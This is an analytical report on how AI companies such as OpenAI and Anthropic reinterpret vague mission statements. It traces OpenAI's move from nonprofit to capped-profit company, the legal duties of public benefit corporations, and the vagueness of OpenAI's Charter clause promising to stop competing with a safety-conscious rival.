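# How AI Developers Reinterpret Vague Mission Statements

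## What a mission statement fixes and what it leaves open

A mission statement is a short declaration of an organisation's purpose. Most companies have one, and its wording usually has little practical effect. The leading AI developers are unusual because their founders held that the technology mattered too much to leave to ordinary commercial incentives. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the legal scholar Lévesque (2026) finds this premise at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders wrote mission statements that reflected it, and some built unusual legal structures around those missions.

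OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, which is owned by Alphabet. Elon Musk announced xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2023 and merged it with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. It is now called SpaceXAI. The table gives the four companies' current mission sentences, taken from OpenAI's *Our structure*, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* and SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*.

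| Company | Mission | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation |
| Anthropic | "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" | Public benefit corporation |
| Google DeepMind | "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Part of an ordinary corporation, Alphabet |
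| xAI (SpaceXAI) | "to build AI tools that assist researchers in solving complex challenges" and in developing new technologies | Part of an ordinary corporation, SpaceX |

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Transformative AI" is a looser term that roughly means AI powerful enough to decisively influence a wide range of human activity.

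Three of the four sentences have humanity or the world as the beneficiary. Two add "safely" or "responsibly". None contains a date, a quantity, a method, or an account of how the benefit should be divided.

The xAI mission statement is the outlier and the least settled. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, reported that the company's mission at launch was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Its parent company, SpaceX, has since adopted that phrase. Goldman and Isidore (2026), in *SpaceX files for long-awaited public stock offering*, quote a SpaceX mission that places it between making life multiplanetary and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". SpaceXAI's own site mentions assisting researchers and, further down the page, helping humanity understand the world better. None of these versions mentions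 safety.

A mission to benefit all of humanity rules out few of the choices an AI developer faces. Suppose a laboratory discovers a much better way to train AI systems. It could publish the method so that everyone can use it and outsiders can look for flaws, or keep it secret so that nobody reckless gets hold of it. The mission can justify either choice. It can also justify racing to the front so that careful people get there first, or stopping because racing leaves no time for care. It can even justify different ways of raising money, since a charity has no investors to please and a company that sells shares can afford the computers. This report uses the term *thin intent* for a stated purpose that names a desired outcome but rules out few ways of pursuing it.

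A vague mission statement still rules some things out. OpenAI could not reconcile its mission with a plan to reserve AGI for its shareholders or for one country. Mission statements also differ in whether they commit a developer to building AI. OpenAI's verb, "ensure", does not oblige it to build anything, and under its Charter it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach the same outcome. Google DeepMind's verb is "build", so it could hardly claim to be carrying out its mission if it permanently stopped building AI. Anthropic's mission and legal purpose differ slightly on this point. Its mission concerns the world's AI transition, which it might in principle serve without developing AI itself. Its legal purpose, as given in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to list its shares, is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced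 AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, which implies that it should be developing something.

### Purpose, method and the beliefs in between

An organisation's mission is the purpose it exists to serve, and its strategy is how it pursues that purpose. OpenAI makes this distinction itself, describing its Charter as the principles it uses to "execute on" its mission and as a "strategy" it had refined over two years. On that reading, the one sentence about AGI and humanity is the mission, and everything else in the Charter is strategy, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

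Deriving a strategy from the mission requires beliefs about the world, such as how soon the technology will arrive, who else is building it, how much money the work needs, and whether rivals can be trusted. Anthropic is unusually open about this step. *Claude's Constitution* describes the company's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. The argument depends on that condition, so someone who shares Anthropic's mission but thinks powerful AI is coming mainly because companies like Anthropic are building it will arrive at the opposite strategy.

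A change of strategy is weak evidence that a company has betrayed its mission, because new facts ought to change strategies. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a change is sincere, because a company under financial pressure can revise its beliefs as easily as its plans, and may not notice that it is doing so.

### The colonel and the lieutenant

Prussian army officers faced this problem in the nineteenth century. Their detailed orders were often out of date by the time troops acted on them, so they began telling subordinates what an operation was for and letting them choose how to carry it out. The US Army teaches a version of this practice as *commander's intent*: a short, plain statement of an operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that define its end.

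Suppose a colonel orders a platoon to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross the river before dark. A flood carries the bridge away, and the enemy heads for a ford two miles upstream. A lieutenant who knows only the order will stay where the bridge was, but one who also knows its purpose will march to the ford, and nobody will accuse her of disobedience.

The case for a short fixed mission at an AI company is much the same. In 2015 OpenAI's founders could not have known which methods would work or what the computers would cost, so writing a method into the mission would have tied them to a guess. For example, OpenAI said in its Charter that it was publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. If its founding text had required it to publish without exception, it would have had to choose between breaking its word and releasing something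 it thought dangerous.

But the lieutenant has several advantages over an AI company's directors. One is that she can recognise the end state, because at nightfall she can see whether the enemy is across the river. No comparable test exists for whether AGI benefits all of humanity. People could disagree for decades after the event, and some might lose while most gain. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, corporate governance experts say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. "Understand the universe" is an even harder end state to recognise, since no one can say what finishing would look like.

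A military commander's orders include a boundary she may not cross, rules on when her soldiers may fire, and a time by which she must report. AI companies also set limits for themselves, but they put them in charters and safety policies rather than in the mission statement, and the people under those limits can usually revise them.

The platoon leader also has a colonel who can correct her. She explains her plan to him before the platoon moves, and he tells her if she has misunderstood. If she marches the wrong way, he can recall her or relieve her of command. In OpenAI's Charter, a possible counterpart to the colonel is humanity, to whom the company owes its "primary fiduciary duty", meaning its duty to act loyally on someone else's behalf. But humanity can't hear a briefing or give orders, so some smaller body has to correct an AI company's reading of its mission on humanity's behalf. Much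 of the argument about these companies concerns which body that is and whether it can act.

### Four kinds of change

People who accuse a company of abandoning its mission often mean different things. A hypothetical hospital charity helps distinguish them. Its founding deed states its purpose as "to care for the sick of Millbrook, free of charge", and it has run a small hospital for fifty years.

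*Reinterpretation* means keeping the words of a mission but drawing a different strategy from them. For example, a hospital's trustees might close half the beds and spend the money on district nurses because they now think most patients do better at home. The founding deed stays the same, and the trustees are still recognisably pursuing its original purpose, whether or not they are right about home care.

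*Rewording* means changing the text of the mission or of the principles attached to it. For example, the trustees amend the deed to remove "free of charge". Rewording is the easiest change to prove because it leaves two documents to compare, though people can still disagree about how much the difference matters. Willison (2026), a software developer, read Anthropic's incorporation papers and found that its stated public benefit in 2021 was "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, changed this to the long-term benefit of humanity. A reader could see this as tidier wording, or could notice that "long term" leaves room for considerable short-term sacrifice.

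*Redefinition* means keeping the sentence but changing the meaning of one of its terms. For example, the trustees could adopt a rule that "the sick" means patients whom a doctor expects to recover within thirty days. The deed's wording would stay the same, but everybody with a chronic illness would lose their care. Redefinition can have the same effect as rewording without the vote that an amendment would need, so a technical term with no settled meaning, such as AGI, is a weak point in any mission statement.

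*Abandonment* means giving up the purpose, whether or not the wording changes. For example, the trustees keep the plaque by the door but rent out the building as offices and treat no patients.

The hardest part is distinguishing reinterpretation from abandonment. A workable test is whether someone who cared only about the original purpose, and knew what the trustees knew, could have chosen the new strategy. The district nurses example passes this test and the office lease example fails it. Many real decisions fall in between, and for those the test is mostly useful for identifying missing evidence, such as what the decision-makers believed at the time and what else they stood to gain.

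### Who decides

*Interpretive authority* is the power to decide what a mission requires and have the decision carried out, not just to hold an opinion about it. Someone with this authority could make a hospital close beds or stop it from doing so. Anthropic tells its staff in *Making AI systems you can rely on* that the mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions" and that each of them should take personal ownership of it. That may well describe the company's culture accurately, but when two employees read the mission differently, its wording can't settle the disagreement, and somebody with authority over both has to choose.

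Formal authority is usually easy to locate because a document sets out who appoints whom. At OpenAI, the nonprofit Foundation appoints every director of the company beneath it and can replace them at any time. At Anthropic, a group of trustees with no financial stake elects part of the board. But people with formal authority may not be able to use it in practice, particularly if the managers they are supposed to correct control the staff, the money and the information.

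*Capture* occurs when those who carry out a mission read it to suit their own interests and nobody else can correct them. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the Millbrook trustees own the firm that supplies the district nurses, and their reading of the deed now makes them money. If a court can reverse their decision, and would, the charity has a conflict of interest but has not been captured. It is also not captured if nobody can overrule the trustees but they keep choosing what is best for patients at their own expense, although the patients are then relying on luck.

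A board can interpret a vague mission statement in its own favour and honestly believe that interpretation. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press about "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley where people sincerely think their work is for the good of humanity. She added that such people may not know the right questions to ask about public benefit.

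### What the law adds

The law provides some of the correction that humanity cannot, and how much it provides depends on the organisation's legal form. The outline below covers US law, under which all four companies operate.

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. Its founding document commits it to a charitable purpose, its assets must be used for that purpose, and its directors must be loyal to it. Federal tax law also bars insiders from taking the profits. If directors breach these duties, the main enforcer is the state attorney general, who acts for the public. Fellow directors can usually sue too, but donors and beneficiaries mostly cannot, with exceptions that vary by state. OpenAI reports that it talked with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year before completing its restructuring in October 2025, which gives some idea of the leverage these officials have.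 But they can stop theft more easily than they can stop directors from misreading the mission. Selling the charity's building to a cousin below its value breaks a clear rule, whereas a director who honestly adopts a debatable view of "benefits all of humanity" has exercised judgement, and courts are reluctant to substitute their own.

Directors of an ordinary business corporation owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. In a 2010 dispute between eBay and the founders of Craigslist, a Delaware judge ruled that directors of a for-profit corporation may not openly adopt a policy of not maximising its value for its stockholders. But courts defer to directors' business judgement, so a board that wants to spend money on safety or delay a product need only connect the decision to the company's long-run interests. Directors have less freedom when somebody offers to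 buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said the directors would have breached their duties by refusing so high an offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

A mission adds almost nothing to these duties unless it is part of the corporation's legal purpose. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were never legally binding. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, and so is SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

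The public benefit corporation sits between the two. It is a for-profit company with shareholders, and its charter must name a public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI's company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The statute requires directors to weigh mission and commercial success when they conflict, and it protects their decision if they were informed, had no personal stake, and did not reach a result that no sensible person would approve. It does not ensure that "the company's mission and commercial success advance together", as OpenAI says the form does. A company can write stricter terms into its charter, but the default gives directors a great deal of discretion.

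The reporting requirements are also light. A Delaware public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years that gives its public benefit objectives, the standards its board has chosen for measuring progress, and an assessment of how it has done. Unless its charter requires more, the corporation doesn't have to get the statement checked by an outsider or make it public.

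Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in an unlisted company those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion when it restructured, which made the whole company worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. Once a company lists on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. DT Next's *Corporate experiment* put Anthropic's expected value on listing above $1.4 trillion, and at that size $2 million worth of shares would be little more than a millionth of the company. Going public exposes a company to more pressure for profit, but it also lets far more people sue over its mission. All of them are shareholders, so they have a financial interest in one side of the balance they would be asking a court to review. A member of the public who thinks the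 company is harming humanity has no claim under these rules.

Nobody knows how this will work for companies this large. The listed public benefit corporations so far have been businesses like the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, and Delaware's courts have had few chances to explain what counts as a proper balance.

Lévesque concludes that these companies, whatever their legal form, end up resolving the tension in favour of financial interest. The companies answer that the money serves the mission. Both claims are about particular decisions, so they have to be checked by looking at who made each decision and what evidence they had. When one of these developers derived a new strategy from an old mission statement, could anyone who did not stand to gain from the strategy have stopped it? Would a more exact statement have made any difference?

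## OpenAI's move from open research to a profit-making company, 2015 to 2020

OpenAI's founders stated a vague mission but also said how they would pursue it, including through open publication and freedom from investors. By the end of 2020, OpenAI had moved away from both and cited the mission as the reason.

The founders expected arguments about what the purpose meant. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed to Elon Musk that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide when it was unclear how to apply that phrase: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it. The forum post *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their exchange and other messages made public by Musk's later lawsuit.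 The five never sat as a panel, and OpenAI's board became responsible for interpreting the purpose.

### The founding documents

In December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company. Its stated goal was to develop AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free from any "need to generate financial return". The founders said that without financial obligations they could focus better on how their research affected people. They would strongly encourage researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Backers including Musk, Altman and Amazon's cloud business had committed $1 billion.

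OpenAI's 2015 announcement originally said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the version now on its website omits "safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the original wording, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the same week. Whatever the reason for the change, it makes the founders look more committed to openness than they were, because the original wording left room to withhold something dangerous.

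The document with legal force is OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, a copy of which accompanies its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). In it, OpenAI gave its specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" and was "not organized for the private gain of any person". The words "seek" and "when applicable" make each release a matter of judgement, which the bylaws leave to the board. The directors elect and remove one another, and only they can amend the bylaws. Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The version adopted in January 2016 contains no such clause, but the board had little need for one because it already had full control of the organisation.

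OpenAI was more specific in its September 2016 application for tax exemption. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press report, quotes the application. OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". It said it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit firms and intended to make its research freely available to the public, and it called regular sharing of that research "central to the mission".

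A charity is allowed to change its plans. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that the application looked typical and that OpenAI only had to report later changes on its annual returns, which it did. The phrase "central to the mission" is harder to justify as a change of plans, because it makes openness part of the purpose rather than a method of achieving it.

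### What "open" meant

Before OpenAI sent in that application, its founders had agreed among themselves that openness was temporary. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is omitted from the published emails wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour.

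Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves too quickly for anyone to react. He argued that if this can happen, and if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

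OpenAI (2024) cites this exchange as evidence that Musk understood the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI, and it is good evidence of that. But in the body of its post, OpenAI ends the quotation just before Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI had a private reason for openness as well as a public one, and the private reason would weaken once it had hired the people it wanted.

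The founders gave outsiders some indication of the time limit. In March 2016 a fact-checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted an answer saying that OpenAI was doing so in the short term, might later hold back something dangerous, and would always give away the benefits. Musk approved the draft. No such qualification appears in the passages that the Associated Press quotes from the tax application six months later, but one does appear in the 2018 Charter.

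OpenAI first held back a major result on safety grounds in February 2019. The result was GPT-2, a language model (a system trained to predict the next word in a text) that could write unusually fluent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had built and released their own copy. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

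Withholding GPT-2 was a reasonable interpretation of OpenAI's mission, even if its critics may have been right about the danger. OpenAI had announced the principle in its Charter ten months earlier, explained the decision when it made it, and eventually published the model. It also made no obvious financial gain from withholding it.

### The 2017 dispute over control

The pressure to raise money came from the cost of computing. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that large computing clusters helped but mattered less than ideas from top people. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to run one experiment across hundreds of processors, and he estimated that a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for hardware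 and $5–6 million to run for a year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000. After OpenAI's expansion, he wrote, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially.

The founders soon concluded that a charity might not be able to pay for this. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman reported on 13 July that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be now. A week later Brockman set out a path in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and at some point a government project. On 28 August the California attorney general's office received the registration form in which OpenAI described its research as unconstrained by any need for financial return. The same day Shivon Zilis, who was passing messages between Musk and the others, sent him notes on how the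 founders might divide a for-profit's shares.

The founders fell out over who would control the company. By Brockman's account, Musk insisted on 50–60% of the equity. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but expected this to change quickly, with his influence falling to about 25% as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him they no longer trusted that his control would shrink. They wrote that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship. Although OpenAI's purpose was vague, they thought it ruled out such control.

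In the same email, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main concern. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. Musk ended the talks that day and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. The next morning Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and within two days Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with it too.

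Brockman was less settled in private. Fortune (2026) quotes notes from that September in which he asked "what will take me to $1B?" and wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Fortune reports that he and Altman assured Musk on 6 November that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Afterwards Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to that, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a B-corp is, loosely, a public benefit corporation). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* takes those words from a judge's ruling. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) reproduces another entry, in which Brockman thought it would be wrong to "steal the nonprofit" from Musk by converting it without him. Under oath, he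 agreed that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motive.

OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had cherry-picked from the journal and that the surrounding entries told a different story. Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, reported Brockman's testimony that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The wider record shows that Musk had been willing to abandon the nonprofit form that summer and that the quarrel was about who would control a for-profit, so he can't easily claim that the idea of a for-profit itself betrayed the mission. Brockman's motive is less clear, because he worried about both the mission and his own fortune in the same notes and may not have been able to say which mattered more to him.

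In 2017, Musk and the researchers both had a stake in how OpenAI's mission was interpreted, but neither could impose a self-serving interpretation on the other, because Musk supplied most of the money and the researchers could quit. This mutual check ended in February 2018, when Musk left the board after endorsing a plan to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla.

### How the capped-profit company worked

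The remaining founders kept looking for a way to raise money. They considered selling digital tokens, but the idea worried some of the safety staff, and Musk refused to support it while he was still on the board. By March 2018 Altman was sketching an investment with returns capped at 50 times the money put in.

A year later OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could offer stakes to investors and employees. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything a stake earned above its cap would go to the nonprofit. Most of OpenAI's staff moved to the new company.

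TechCrunch illustrated the limit with a $10 million investment, which could return $1 billion before the cap applied. If the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Leaving aside dilution from later share sales, OpenAI LP would have to become a hundred times more valuable before the nonprofit received any money from this investor's cap. The nonprofit did not depend entirely on the cap, since it also received its own investor's interest in return for what it contributed to the company.

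OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor. Altman described it in 2021 as being in "single digits", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. So the 100-fold limit compensated investors for early risk. OpenAI dropped all the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

The cap determined who received the profits, and other rules were meant to keep investors from influencing decisions. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first legal obligation was to advance the Charter. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came first, even if they lost their stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI reported in a later tax filing that the partnership agreement advised investors to regard their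 money "in the spirit of a donation".

These protections are stronger than most companies offer, but they left the same board to decide when a conflict existed and what the mission required. Of the eight directors OpenAI listed in March 2019, three worked for the company, and a fourth was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in it. The voting rule also doesn't address directors who own no shares but strongly want the company to succeed. Only the tax authorities and the state attorneys general could correct the board from outside.

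In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which in return made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for licensing technology. Fortune (2019) explained that the investment was attractive because OpenAI paid market rates for computing, while many of its rivals belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not.

The licensing is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had told the public four months earlier. It had said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. The draft that Altman sent Musk five days before the announcement also said OpenAI was open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing in the interim". OpenAI cut that clause from the published version, along with an admission that the founders had considered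 becoming an ordinary for-profit and "were afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission".

### Testing the argument from the need for capital

OpenAI's case for the new company, put together from the emails, the Charter and the 2019 announcement, runs like this:

1. Humanity will benefit from AGI only if somebody builds it well, and OpenAI has to be at the frontier to make sure of that.
2. Building AGI takes enormous computing power.
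3. Computing power on that scale costs billions of dollars.
4. Nobody will supply billions without the prospect of a return.
5. So the mission requires OpenAI to offer investors a return.

The claim about computing has held up best. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had much the same basic design as GPT-2, but it had more than a hundred times as many parameters and was far more capable. Sutskever was too optimistic about timing, and in 2017 he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. But he changed his mind about computing clusters for technical reasons that other researchers could check, which is roughly how a belief should come to change a charity's strategy.

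Whether OpenAI needed billions in cash for computing depended on how fast its computing costs grew. The nonprofit could probably have met Sutskever's July 2017 request on its own. On its tax returns, OpenAI reported gross receipts of $13.8 million for 2016 and $33.2 million for 2017. But if hardware spending had started at $12 million and tripled every year, it would have reached about $970 million in the fifth year, and gross receipts for 2019 were only $31.9 million.

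A charity can also get computing for less than full price. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would promote Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotional conditions. The deal shows that a large company would help a nonprofit without owning part of it, though only on the scale of tens of millions of dollars. The government project on Brockman's list might have supplied more, but the published emails don't show anyone developing the idea.

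OpenAI had less evidence that raising capital required offering investors a return. By its own 2024 account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everybody else, a small fraction of the $1 billion announced at the start. This shortfall may not show that philanthropy had failed, because it is not clear how hard anyone had tried to raise donations. In September 2017 Zilis recorded that Brockman and Sutskever thought hundreds of millions in donations were possible with "a definitive effort", while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. One possible donor disliked the move towards a for-profit and had hinted at giving more if OpenAI stayed a charity. In January 2018 Brockman reported an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years,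 even if it grew aggressively.

Still, nobody in these emails identifies a donor ready to give billions, and Microsoft invested its first billion within months of OpenAI offering a return. If OpenAI had to spend at that rate, it very probably needed investors, but this does not show how large their return had to be. OpenAI considered capping it at 50 times their investment and settled on 100, and the mission gives no basis for choosing between those numbers.

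OpenAI's mission does not oblige it to build AGI itself, so the rest of its argument depends on the claim that it had to be at the frontier. A laboratory of a hundred people could have studied safety, tested other companies' systems and advised governments on a nonprofit's budget. OpenAI rejected that course in its Charter, arguing that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It might have been right, since companies tend to listen to their competitors. But this was a judgement about influence, made with little evidence either way by people who wanted to build AGI.

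The argument also depends on an unstated premise that OpenAI could take investors' money without its judgement changing. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, raised the problem with Musk in January 2018. He thought a for-profit would attract a lot of investment, but that the investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". The founders had made the same point in 2015, when they said their research could focus on people because it was free from financial obligations. OpenAI responded to this concern with the voting rules and the cap.

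### GPT-3 and OpenAI's reply

In June 2020 OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3 through an interface that it began charging for in the autumn. Users sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's response, but never obtained the model itself. OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the model openly: selling access would help pay for research, few outsiders had the hardware to run a model that size, and OpenAI could cut off anybody who misused it, which it could not do after publishing the model. In September it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which gained access to the underlying technology that other customers did not have.

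Each of those reasons is sensible, and the last is almost the same argument Sutskever made in 2016. But since OpenAI held back GPT-2, secrecy had become a source of income, so the company now had both safety and commercial reasons to keep a model closed. Outsiders could no longer learn much about its motives from that decision. GPT-3 was also a commercial product, and OpenAI had told the tax authorities that it did not plan to develop any. The Microsoft licence hardly gave access "on a nondiscriminatory basis", a phrase from the same application.

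OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that the organisation's missions and goals had remained constant, while its way of carrying them out had evolved with the technology. OpenAI now believes the best way to fulfil its mission is to offer products, many of them free, that help people solve problems. It also believes that commercial partnerships have helped. On this view, the tax application described the means that seemed best in 2016, and it would have been foolish to keep to them after learning what AGI would cost.

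Reinterpretation explains much of what happened. The beneficiary has always been humanity, and the founders were discussing limits on openness within a month of the launch. But OpenAI also reworded its purpose. The 2015 goal included freedom from the need for a financial return, while the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter includes only ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2020, OpenAI put the newer purpose into its certificate of incorporation, replacing the one about funding research and distributing technology. Its annual tax filings changed too, as *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) recounts. OpenAI can argue that the financial clause was only ever a method. If that is right, the founders had still written the method into the goal, and the same board that wanted investors was free to remove it.

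The amendment kept the bar on private gain. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, in which critics asked the state attorneys general to intervene, quotes both the bar and the new purpose. The bar applies to the nonprofit, while the investors held their stakes in the company beneath it. Specialists in charity law told the Associated Press that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to arrange its structure within the rules, although some wondered whether it had become too large and ambitious for them.

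## OpenAI's promise to stop competing, and its reasons for racing

OpenAI's April 2018 Charter contains two promises that are hard to keep together. OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI said it made the second promise because it feared that the last stages of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

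A company can in principle keep both promises by going as fast as it can until a rival pulls ahead, then handing its researchers and computers over to that rival. But a company that stays at the cutting edge for years will have investors, customers and staff who all lose if it stops, and it gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The value of the promise to stop competing therefore depends on how clearly OpenAI stated when it would apply.

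### The stop-and-assist clause

The stop-and-assist clause applies when "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI wrote that it would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI didn't say who would judge whether a project is value-aligned, or whose values it has to share. The natural reading is that it must share the values in the Charter, such as spreading the benefits of AGI widely and not concentrating power. That leaves OpenAI's board and managers to decide whether a competitor lives up to OpenAI's ideals. They are badly placed to decide this fairly, because people who think another laboratory is more trustworthy tend to work there.

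The estimate of the rival's chances has the same problem. It requires forecasting when a secretive competitor will build something nobody has built before, and OpenAI named no outside forecaster and set no standard of evidence. It also wrote only that the condition "might be" typical, so even if everyone agreed that a rival had a 90% chance of success, OpenAI could still say that this case was not typical.

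The promise binds only OpenAI. A rival does not have to accept help, share information or make the same promise. If the rival refused to sign an agreement, OpenAI could still stop competing, but it could hardly assist the rival. Regulators might also challenge an agreement under which one large company stops competing with another, because competition law is very strict about such deals.

It is also unclear who could enforce OpenAI's promise, because a promise to the public doesn't give any particular person a contract to sue on. From 2019, the capped-profit company's first legal obligation was to advance the Charter, so the nonprofit's board had grounds to insist that the company follow the clause. But the board would also have decided whether the clause applied.

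"Stop competing" is also vague. It could mean that OpenAI would stop training more powerful models but keep selling its existing ones, or that it would leave the market altogether. The difference hardly mattered in 2018 because OpenAI had nothing to sell. By 2026, stopping training would have meant pausing research, while leaving the market would have meant closing a very large business.

### Whether a rival could have triggered the clause in 2026

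Anthropic is the obvious candidate, as a leading competitor that describes its purpose in terms of safety.

If the clause requires OpenAI to be satisfied that the rival is safe, it could not have applied. At The New York Times' DealBook Summit, held the day before Anthropic's shares were expected to start trading, an interviewer asked Altman about Anthropic's safety practices. He answered "I don't know", according to TheWrap, and added that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He may well have been right about both, but on this reading, not knowing whether a rival is safe is enough to release OpenAI from the promise, and OpenAI has no duty to find out.

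A neutral judge would look at what Anthropic does. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. A safety-conscious project would do this. Whether Anthropic is "value-aligned" is more debatable. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) recounts that Anthropic refused in February to give the US government unfettered military access to its AI, and that OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War. An observer could conclude that Anthropic was closer to the Charter's ideals than OpenAI was, or that the two companies disagree about what benefits humanity, in which case OpenAI would not consider Anthropic aligned with its values.

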